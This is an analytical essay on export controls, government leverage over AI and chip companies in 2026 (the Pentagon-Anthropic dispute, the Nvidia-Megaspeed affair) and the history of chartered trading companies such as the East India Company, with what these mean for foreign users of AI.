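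The most careful analysis is *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It examines an earlier study in which American companies held 63% of the market in 1996–98, a much lower starting point, and questions whether its figures show that ITAR caused the decline. The American share could have fallen for other reasons. Two companies that planned satellite telephone networks went bankrupt in 1999, and the euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar by late 2000, which made European satellites cheaper.

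Competitors' behaviour is better evidence that the rules did some harm. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that European companies responded by avoiding American parts and becoming "ITAR-free". The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold ITAR-free satellites that customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets, while the rules in effect forbade launching American satellites on them. European companies would not have redesigned satellites to avoid rules that their customers didn't mind. But the label was not always accurate, because Thales Alenia Space said in 2013 that American suppliers had wrongly told it that some of their parts were free of the controls.

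A law signed in January 2013 let the president ease the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in 2014. American companies still could not sell them to China or launch them there. In Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), analysts and executives had warned that some buyers might never return.

Lost exports also made the remaining manufacturers more dependent on Washington. Breaking Defense called the American space industry "a de facto arsenal sustained almost exclusively by U.S. military purchases". This is an exaggeration, but companies like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which also built military satellites, could survive the loss of foreign customers more easily than a company that sold mainly commercial satellites.

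### SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril

Since the 1990s, new companies have taken business from the large contractors. The Defense Department's 2022 table lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as sellers of launch rockets in 2020. The two had merged their rocket businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance, which gave them a near monopoly on military launches. But SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete, and in 2016 it won a contract to launch a navigation satellite for about $83 million, about 40% less than the Air Force had expected to pay.

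In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 planned launches among three companies. SpaceX got 28, worth about $5.9 billion, United Launch Alliance got 19, worth $5.4 billion, and Blue Origin got seven, worth $2.4 billion. The old contractors lost their monopoly, but one company still has more than half of these launches.

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, also went to court, and in 2016 won a ruling that the Army had to consider existing commercial products before paying to develop new ones. In August 2025 the Army signed a ten-year agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software, replacing 75 separate contracts. Anduril, founded in 2017, beat Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 2024 for one of two Air Force contracts to develop drones that fly alongside fighter jets. In March 2025 it won a ten-year Marine Corps contract, worth up to $642 million, for defences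 against small drones.

These are ceilings rather than promised payments, and they are small next to the old contractors' business. Palantir's agreement averages at most $1 billion a year, while Lockheed Martin sold the US government more than $50 billion of goods and services in 2024. The $200 million ceilings the Pentagon gave four AI developers in July 2025 are smaller still. The Air Force also chose an old contractor, Boeing, to build its next fighter in March 2025.

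The newcomers had rich backers and, in SpaceX's case, large NASA contracts. They have mostly succeeded with products they could develop at their own expense and show to the Pentagon, such as rockets, software and drones. Companies do not build aircraft carriers this way. No law barred the newcomers from bidding, though two of them had to sue. An AI regime with a closed list of licensed companies would prevent this kind of entry, however good the newcomer's product was.

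### When controls help home companies

American controls hurt exporters of fighter jets less than exporters of satellites. The F-35 is the only stealth fighter that most American allies can buy, and about 20 countries, including the United States, have bought or ordered it despite strict American conditions. Sweden's competing Gripen has an engine based on an American design, so Sweden needs Washington's permission to export it.

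If a buyer values an American product at $30 million more than the best foreign one, but expects licence delays and restrictions to cost it $40 million, it will buy the foreign product. If the American advantage were $100 million, the buyer would accept the restrictions, and the seller would lose little. The control also helps the seller if it holds back the foreign competitor, as it can with the Gripen.

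Controls therefore tend to favour home companies when foreign substitutes are weak or depend on home technology, and to harm them when the substitutes are strong and independent. The two cases suggest this pattern but can't prove it, since fighters and satellites differ in many other ways. The effect can also change over time, because customers who dislike the restrictions give foreign companies a reason to develop substitutes, as European satellite makers did.

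By this test, limiting foreign access to American AI models would cost developers most in everyday work, where foreign open-weight models are close substitutes, and less in cybersecurity, where they are not. Chip customers have the fewest alternatives, but China is spending heavily to change that.

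## Whether governments control their AI companies or depend on them

The Pentagon can discipline Lockheed Martin by buying less from it, but it has less of this leverage over AI developers, which sell mostly to private customers. Its 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3% of the annualized revenue the company had reached by August 2026. A government that wants to control such a company needs other means, and the US government tried several in 2026.

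### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute that ECAEF used as its main example has developed considerably since May. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a small site that covers AI disputes, takes its dates from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the second day. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

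That deadline is a rough measure of how much the Pentagon relied on Claude, since a customer that could switch overnight wouldn't need half a year. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera, says the military reportedly used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that the Pentagon also used it in the Iran war, after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays that report, also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Asked in November whether the department still used Claude, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves room for other uses.

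The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that the Pentagon wanted to make a public example of the company and called its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

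The courts could disagree because the laws differ. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the same risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Washington judges therefore did not have to find that Anthropic meant any harm. They also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before acting, calling it a harmless error.

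The evidence against Anthropic was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear that an uncooperative model could lead to deaths was reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

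Under that reading, a company's own safety rules can count as a security risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the law may now apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

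On 18 November, the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

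The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but could not make it sign. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has tested that figure, and the company still listed at about $2 trillion with its two prohibitions in place.

When Hegseth announced the designation in February, he said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and they rent Anthropic most of its computing power, so a ban that broad could have stopped the company from running its models for any customer. The injunction that Judge Lin granted in August still blocks the wider measures, so Anthropic's ability to refuse the government has depended partly on a court.

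### The June orders

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a White House executive order from early June that invited developers to show their most capable models to the government before any other outside partner saw them. Officials decide which models qualify using a classified threshold, so a company abroad can't find out whether a model it relies on is covered. EU officials can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but their legal powers are published.

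The American scheme is voluntary, though RUSI doubts that this means much for a company the government has just called a security risk. RUSI also notes that early access has commercial value for the developer. A company that officials know and trust is better placed to win contracts. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the state controls the company, because the company might have cooperated to gain an advantage over its rivals.

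The second step came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak (a way for users to get round a model's restrictions) was. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulty of complying.

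A company that sells access over the internet usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, but seldom their citizenship. The order covered a German student in Boston but not an American in Berlin. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of millions of people to obey it exactly.

Talks between Anthropic and Washington restored access. After a meeting at the G7 summit in France, President Trump said Anthropic was no longer a security threat, and the two sides began work on a framework for judging how severe a model's flaws are. The government lifted the order within weeks. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the same summit, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order. Nobody representing the foreign users took part in settling the dispute.

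Anthropic refused the Pentagon, a customer, but obeyed the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Whether the government is acting as a customer or a regulator matters more than how willing the company is to resist. A developer can turn down a contract and keep selling to everyone else, but it risks penalties if it defies an export order. Limiting advanced AI to a few states would put more of a developer's business under such orders.

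### What the government can't do without

The US government owns no frontier model, and it rents much of its computing power. Since 2022 the Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Those four are among the five companies that hold most of the world's AI compute. Officials could slowly move work from one of the four to another, but they could not quickly move it to anyone else.

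The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows both its power over AI developers and its dependence on them. It could blacklist Anthropic because another developer, OpenAI, was willing to accept its terms. Yet in May, while the blacklisting was in force, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government had to handle, because the model was good at finding security flaws. With several developers at the frontier, the state can punish one and buy from another. If a regime cut the number to one or two, each would be much harder to punish.

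### The Megaspeed affair

The best evidence that a company influenced the state concerns Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, and in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether some of those chips had reached China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's account. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's offices in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation.

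In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export blacklist. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly received a classified memo in the spring that warned of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. China denies the allegation, and the Justice Department has reached no conclusion.

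Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees Commerce, made a more serious accusation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) cites reports that the department suspended its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* reports that, according to her letter, the lawyer apparently had permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. Cantwell also asked whether Cantor Fitzgerald's reported $1.2 billion holding of Nvidia shares had affected enforcement. Lutnick used to run the financial firm, and his sons run it now.

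Parts of this have innocent explanations. The Justice Department had asked to take over the case, and an agency normally sets its own inquiry aside when prosecutors do that. An unnamed person familiar with the investigation denied to the Associated Press that Nvidia had intervened. A trading firm such as Cantor may hold shares for clients or to cover other trades, so the size of its stake proves little. Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* notes that no authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. Megaspeed told NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that its business is lawful.

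The delay in blacklisting is better established, because a cabinet member confirmed it, and it fits a pattern. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. The department closed that gap a year later, after an anonymous paper about it circulated in Washington, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). One industry source guessed that hundreds of thousands of chips had been bought this way. Nvidia replied that a separate letter from Commerce had forbidden such sales all along.

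The department's reluctance could have causes other than Nvidia's influence. Diplomacy probably explains why Washington suspended its rule against the majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, since it did so as part of a trade truce with China. Commerce also doubted its own powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had long advised companies that renting out computing power fell outside export law, and had supported a bill in Congress to change this.

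The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access, which came out within days of Bessent's complaint. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security named them in its announcement. Agencies rarely disown a rule in their own press release, and WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign of a split inside the government. If Nvidia had captured any part of the government, it was only the Commerce Department, which the others overruled once the matter became a public scandal.

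Commerce later added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its blacklist. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on these controls, objected that Commerce had left out a provision that extends the ban to chips made abroad with American technology, which include most of Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the listing will still work for the most advanced chips because a different rule already covers those wherever they are made.

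### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned on 11 November over the affair. On 17 November the chairman said that the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to dates in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. In the meantime, Trump had called for his return and Vice President JD Vance had urged the board to bring him back. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, as quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report.

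Nvidia confirmed part of this. *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had satisfied the board that Huang posed no security risk. The US government had thus helped to choose Nvidia's chief executive, although it held no shares in the company.

But the directors had their own reasons. Many employees wanted Huang back, and the share price rose 31% on the day of the announcement. The government also depended on Nvidia, whose troubles had helped drag the American stock market down for seven days in a row. Trump conceded that the fall "probably" affected his thinking, and a president who wants rising markets can't easily let a company of that size falter. Trump also didn't speak for the whole state, since three House committees were still preparing to question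 Huang.

### Lobbying and exchanges of staff

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying each quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, and each reported roughly $3 million for 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024. These are small sums for companies of this size, and they are a poor guide to results. Anthropic, for example, roughly quadrupled its spending in 2025, and the Pentagon blacklisted it two months later.

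Nvidia reported spending only $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, though it spent far more the next year. It still got much of what it wanted on sales to China. NPR reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump personally to loosen the restrictions. Lobbying filings list lobbyists' fees and the issues they raised, but not how often a chief executive spoke to the president, and those conversations probably mattered more.

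People also move between the companies and the state. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's technology chief and OpenAI's head of product. Such appointments give each side people who understand the other, which is good evidence that the two are close. It is hard to tell from them which side has control, because an officer who also works for OpenAI could carry influence in either direction.

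### Champions elsewhere

China's government has built its control into the companies. Communist Party rules require a Party branch in any firm with at least three Party members, and company law requires the firm to accommodate it. In 2021 a state investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Another state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023, and city-owned funds have invested in Zhipu. The best sign of this control is that no company is known to have challenged Beijing's instruction in 2025 to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, even though the companies wanted it.

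The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the president's brother, chairs both the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the investment company MGX, which G42 and a state fund set up in 2024. But G42 also has to satisfy the US government. It needs American licences for its chips, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board.

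France supports Mistral, its leading AI developer, mostly as a customer and promoter. Its public investment bank owns a small stake, its armed forces have signed an agreement to use the models, and President Macron has urged people to download the company's chatbot. Mistral's largest outside shareholder is ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Mistral has also influenced the government. Cédric O, the French digital minister until 2022, became an adviser and shareholder at Mistral, then argued for lighter rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The French government took a similar position in the negotiations, although it had its own reasons for wanting a strong domestic developer.

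Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so if it ever refused to supply the French army, the army could keep running the models it already had and would lose only future improvements. The Pentagon did not have this option with Claude.

Britain has no comparable company. In mid-2026 a group of firms including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would help to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", RUSI reports. The model may be less sovereign than that suggests, because Thales UK belongs to a French group whose largest shareholder is the French state, and the model will presumably run on foreign chips. But the partners depend heavily on British defence contracts, so the government would have the kind of leverage over them that the Pentagon has over Lockheed Martin but not over Anthropic.

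### Signs of who is in command

Three things are a better guide than shareholdings to whether a government or its AI company would win a dispute: whether one could refuse the other and keep operating, how long each would need to replace the other, and which has information the other lacks.

| Case | Refusal | Replacement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Anthropic refused and survived | The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days | Anthropic knew how it had trained the model |
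| June access order | Anthropic obeyed | Users could turn to other developers | Officials kept their threshold for models secret |
| Commerce and Nvidia | Commerce held out for months, then other departments overruled it | No close substitute for Nvidia | Commerce had to ask Nvidia for sales records |
| Nvidia's chief executive | The board refused, then gave way | The board had named an interim successor | The government knew what its spy inquiry had found |
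| China | No known open refusal | The state can remove managers | Party branches work inside the company |
| G42 in Abu Dhabi | Hardly possible at home | Washington can withhold chips | The security adviser chairs the company |
| Mistral in France | Possible | The army can keep published models | Mistral knows how it trained them |
| British project | Untested | The government could choose other contractors | No model exists yet |

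By these signs, the Chinese and Emirati governments most clearly control their companies. In the American cases, Washington prevailed whenever it used export law or the president intervened in person, but it got less when it acted as a buyer. It was weakest against Nvidia, the company that was hardest for it to replace. ECAEF's claim that strategic control is effectively public therefore fits the June order well but the chip trade before November 2026 rather badly.

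### What it means for a user abroad

A hospital in Kenya that uses an American model could lose it because the developer decides to stop serving the hospital or because the US government orders the developer to. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic chose to bar companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. The hospital's best protection against a developer's own decision is a second supplier, and a commercial developer will often reconsider if enough money is at stake.

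A second American supplier helps much less against a government order than against a developer's decision to drop the hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer has a 5% chance of dropping the hospital in a given year, independently of the others, and that Washington has a 2% chance of cutting off all American models in Kenya. With one supplier, the hospital has about a 6.9% chance of losing access. With two, it has about a 2.2% chance of losing both, almost all of it from the government order. A third American supplier would hardly change that. To guard against the order, the hospital would need an open-weight model or a supplier in another country, and a regime that China had joined could rule out the foreign supplier.

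The two causes also call for different responses. The hospital can take up a company's decision with its account manager under its contract, but a government order is a matter for Kenyan diplomats. They may have something to trade, although European governments with far more to trade did not get the June order onto the agenda. Some companies have promised to resist government orders on their customers' behalf. Microsoft told Europeans in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there. The promise covers Europe, and Microsoft has not yet had to keep it.

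Where state and company are hard to tell apart, the hospital may not learn which of them made the decision. A developer that wants to please officials can withdraw from a country before anyone orders it to and call this a commercial choice. In June, by contrast, the order became public, and users knew within days that Washington had caused the shutdown, even though Anthropic had chosen to extend it to everyone.

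## What happened when states licensed trading companies to rule abroad

From the seventeenth century onwards, European governments licensed chartered companies to trade, fight and rule overseas, making these companies harder to tell apart from states than almost any other business. They governed millions of people who had no vote in the home country, so their history is a good test of whether anyone there would hold a licensed company to account for harming foreigners.

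### What a charter granted

In 1602 the States General, the Dutch parliament, merged several competing trading firms into the Dutch East India Company. Under the company's charter (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*), nobody else could sail from the Dutch provinces past the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan for 21 years, on pain of losing ship and cargo. Beyond those points, the company could make contracts with foreign rulers in the state's name, build forts, keep soldiers, and appoint governors and judges.

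The state kept some control. Governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and the company had to submit its appointments for approval. Fleet commanders had to hand in a written report after each voyage, and officers could take grievances to the States General. If foreigners cheated or mistreated the company, it could recover its loss by whatever means suited the circumstances, but the charter offered no remedy to foreigners whom the company had cheated. The state also invested the company's licence fee of 25,000 pounds in the first ten years of trade.

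Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave the English East India Company a similar monopoly, but *The Rise of the Company-State*, a commentary on the two charters, notes that only the Dutch one explicitly granted powers to wage war and conduct diplomacy. Later English kings gave the English company such powers too. Charles II's charter of 1661, for example, let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers and judge people living in its settlements.

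### An agent of the state or a state of its own

Stern (2011), in *The Company-State*, argues that the English company was a political body long before the 1750s, when historians used to say it stumbled from business into empire. It taxed the people in its settlements, managed public health, planted colonies and went to war. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She found that the company at first described its authority as a privilege from Crown and Parliament, but came to claim that authority as its own as it grew through wars.

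*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman 2020) explains why states let companies rule abroad. European rulers in 1600 wanted Asian trade but could not afford to send fleets and officials. Granting a monopoly cost them little. The companies paid for their own protection, raised money that investors left in for years, and managed distant staff better than royal officials did. The French, Danish and Portuguese kings who copied the model refused to give up control, so few people invested willingly.

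On this account, states stopped using the companies once ruling large populations cost more than it brought in and governments could run distant territories themselves. Governments now rely on AI companies for engineers and computing power rather than ships and soldiers, but the same reasoning suggests they would take over more of the work if they learned to do it.

If Stern is right, a licence can create a body with its own aims, and the terms of the licence will restrain it less as it grows. Phillips and Sharman's account is more reassuring for the home state, which on their view can take back the powers it delegated, but neither account is very reassuring for the people the company rules.

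### Taxes and famine in Bengal

The English company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and a larger alliance that included the Mughal emperor at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The company's commander, Robert Clive, sought this right without a mandate from its directors, according to *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* (2026), an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The company now controlled the revenue, but the local ruler's officials stayed responsible for the courts and the police.

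Clive expected the East India Company to make a net gain of about £1.65 million a year from Bengal. From 1767 the company owed the British government £400,000 a year, close to a quarter of that forecast, so ministers had a reason to want high taxes in Bengal. The US government now has a similar interest in the chip sales to China that it permits, because the Treasury gains from them.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and huge numbers of people starved the next year. Estimates of the deaths range from one million to ten million, in a population of about 30 million. *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, a doctoral dissertation by Borah, puts them at about ten million. The high figure goes back to Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772 and judged that at least a third of the population had died. Nobody had counted the dead, and some historians think he generalised from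 the worst districts.

The tax record is firmer. Hastings told the directors that net revenue in Bengal fell from 15.3 million rupees in 1768–69 to 13.1 million in 1769–70, then rose to 14.0 million in 1770–71 and 15.7 million in 1771–72, more than before the famine. He explained that officials had "violently kept up" the collections, partly by making survivors pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

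The increase in each survivor's tax burden depends on the death toll. Each survivor paid about 55% more in 1771–72 than in 1768–69 if a third of taxpayers had died, but about 7% more if one in 30 had. The company didn't cause the drought, and its officials tried to stop merchants from hoarding and exporting grain, but they spent very little on relief. The Environment & Society Portal, an academic site on environmental history, lists British economic and administrative policies among the causes of the disaster.

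### What moved Parliament to act

News of the famine took months to reach Britain. In a letter printed in May 1771 and indexed by the Country Dance and Song Society, an officer in Calcutta complained that balls and concerts went on while dead bodies lay under the windows. The House of Commons set up a committee to investigate the company in April 1772, two months before the company's finances collapsed, so outrage alone was enough to start an inquiry.

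The outrage in Britain was only partly about the treatment of Indians. The committee concentrated on the fortunes that company officials had taken from Indian rulers, and many Britons resented the officials for using this money to enter Parliament. Samuel Foote's comedy *The Nabob*, which opened in London in June 1772, shows one such official trying to buy a seat in a borough called Bribe 'em. A bill to reform justice in Bengal, introduced that March, lapsed.

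Also in June 1772, a London banker named Alexander Fordyce fled after losing heavily on bets against the company's shares, and bank failures spread through Britain and later to Amsterdam. The company had warehouses full of unsold tea and had been paying a dividend of 12.5%. Once it could no longer borrow, it asked the government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Tea Act, which let the company undercut merchants in the American colonies and provoked the Boston Tea Party. In the same session, Parliament passed the first law to control the company's government of Bengal.

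Borah argues that the famine led to the financial crisis. Tax collections fell short of their 1768–69 level by 3.4 million rupees over the next two years, or roughly £450,000 at the exchange rate Clive used in his forecast. That is about a third of the rescue loan, so the lost taxes probably hurt but can't explain the collapse alone. Wars in southern India, the unsold tea and the high dividend also drained the company's finances.

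The order of events suggests that harm to Indians helped start the inquiry, but risk to British finances got the law passed. Many members of Parliament also had their own money at stake. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* cites a New York Times essay by the historian William Dalrymple, who says about 40% of them owned shares in the company. Their shares gave them a reason both to rescue the company and to restrain employees who got rich at its expense.

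### Eighty-five years of control

| Step | Who gained control | What changed for people in India |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating Act, 1773 | A governor-general and council named by Parliament; ministers saw the company's letters | A royal court in Calcutta could hear cases against Britons; top officials could not take gifts or trade for themselves |
| India Act, 1784 | A board of ministers could overrule the directors on government, war and taxes | Indian rulers could hope for help from ministers against the company |
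| Trial of Warren Hastings, 1788–95 | The House of Lords judged a former governor-general | The Lords acquitted him, and the people he had allegedly wronged received nothing |
| Charter Act, 1813 | Other British merchants could trade with India | Cheap British cloth hurt Indian weavers; 100,000 rupees a year went to education |
| Charter Act, 1833 | The company gave up its commercial trade but went on governing | No Indian could be barred from office for religion or colour, though few got senior posts |
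| Government of India Act, 1858 | The Crown replaced the company | A minister in London answered to Parliament, which Indians could not elect |

The Calcutta court was the most direct of these remedies, but Parliament soon weakened it. An act of 1781 barred the court from hearing cases about the official decisions of the governor-general and council or about tax collection. An Indian could still sue a British merchant there over a debt, but could not sue the government over a tax demand.

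The 1784 act declared that conquest in India was "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy" of the British nation, but the company then conquered most of the subcontinent. Ministers now had the power to stop such wars, but they often approved of them or learned of them too late because a letter took about half a year to arrive.

Hastings's trial came closest to a public reckoning. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, accused him of extorting money from the ruler of Benares and the princesses of Oudh, among other things. The trial lasted seven years. The company, which had benefited from Hastings's conduct, later granted him a pension of £4,000 a year. The case still set a precedent, as he was the first governor-general to face trial at home.

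The laws of 1813 and 1833 took away the company's trade, mainly because British merchants wanted it for themselves, and left governing as its main business. In 1833 Thomas Babington Macaulay, whom Stern quotes, called it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should govern an empire, but Parliament left the company in charge. It also guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from India's taxes.

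Company rule ended only after the rebellion of 1857 threatened Britain's hold on India. The company's army, which Dalrymple puts at more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak, passed to the Crown. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations". Britain did, but it took a war and 85 years from the first act regulating the company, and it didn't make the government answerable to Indians. The famine of 1876–78 killed between 5.6 and 9.6 million people under direct British rule, so a private company's pursuit of profit can't fully explain the famine of 1770. Crown officials also kept collecting taxes during a famine, and the people who paid them couldn't remove either government.

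### The Nabob who sued

Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah, ruler of the Carnatic in south-eastern India, was deep in debt to the East India Company. As security, he let it take over part of his territory and collect the revenue. In 1784 the new board of ministers in London ordered the company's Madras government to give him back control, so oversight from London sometimes helped an Indian ruler.

*Empire in Equity* (Davis, 2022) describes how the Nabob's lawyers also asked the Court of Chancery in London to make the company account for the rents and profits it had taken, as an English landowner might ask of a lender who had held his estate. The company argued that no court could hear the case. Lord Thurlow rejected this defence in 1791 and, according to *Responsible government in the Dominions*, a treatise on colonial law, called a plea denying the jurisdiction of every court absurd.

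In 1793 the court dismissed the Nabob of the Carnatic's case against the East India Company because the company's answer showed that their agreement was a political treaty between two sovereigns, which an English court couldn't enforce. The company had shareholders, directors in London and a royal charter, yet the court treated it like a foreign government. The Nabob's rank also worked against him, because a private lender and borrower could not have made a treaty. He petitioned the House of Lords to reverse the decision, but he died in 1795, and in 1801 the company took over the government of the Carnatic. The politician Richard Sheridan called the takeover one of the most "unjust, inhuman, and atrocious acts" that the British had committed in India, according to *Carnatic question considered*, a pamphlet of 1806.

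Not every claim failed. A judgment on Indian Kanoon, a database of Indian law, explains that later judges let people sue the company for things any private business might do, but not for what it did as a ruler. Inagaki's *Law, Agency and Emergency in British Imperial Politics* studies two cases from the 1820s in which Indian merchants challenged the company's government in the King's Court at Bombay. A merchant suing over a broken contract could have a better chance than a prince suing over a broken treaty, and a farmer who had lost everything to the tax collector had the least chance of all, since collecting taxes was an act of government. Courts still face claims of this kind, and a company acting on a state's orders may argue that the courts can't hear them.

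### Two companies in Africa

Britain revived the chartered company in the 1880s, when it wanted African territory without paying for it. The Royal Niger Company's 1886 charter forbade a trade monopoly, but the company created one through licences and duties that local traders couldn't afford. It shut the people of Brass, in the Niger delta, out of their old markets upriver. In January 1895 they attacked the company's port at Akassa and killed or captured dozens of its African workers, and the Royal Navy destroyed their towns in retaliation.

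The British government then sent Sir John Kirk to investigate, and his report acknowledged the grievance, but the company's rules stayed largely as they were. Britain ended the charter at the start of 1900, mostly because French soldiers were advancing on territory the company couldn't defend. It paid the company £865,000 and promised it half the royalties on minerals in part of the region for 99 years, and the people of Brass received no share of either.

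The British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes founded, governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia from the 1890s to the early 1920s. It seized land and cattle and imposed a hut tax on African households, and the Ndebele and Shona rose against it in 1896. Parliament's main inquiry, in 1897, examined an armed raid by the company's men on the neighbouring Boer republic of the Transvaal rather than the company's treatment of Africans. The government tightened its supervision of the company in 1898, but the risings had also killed hundreds of settlers, so the change is weak evidence that the government was responding to harm to Africans.

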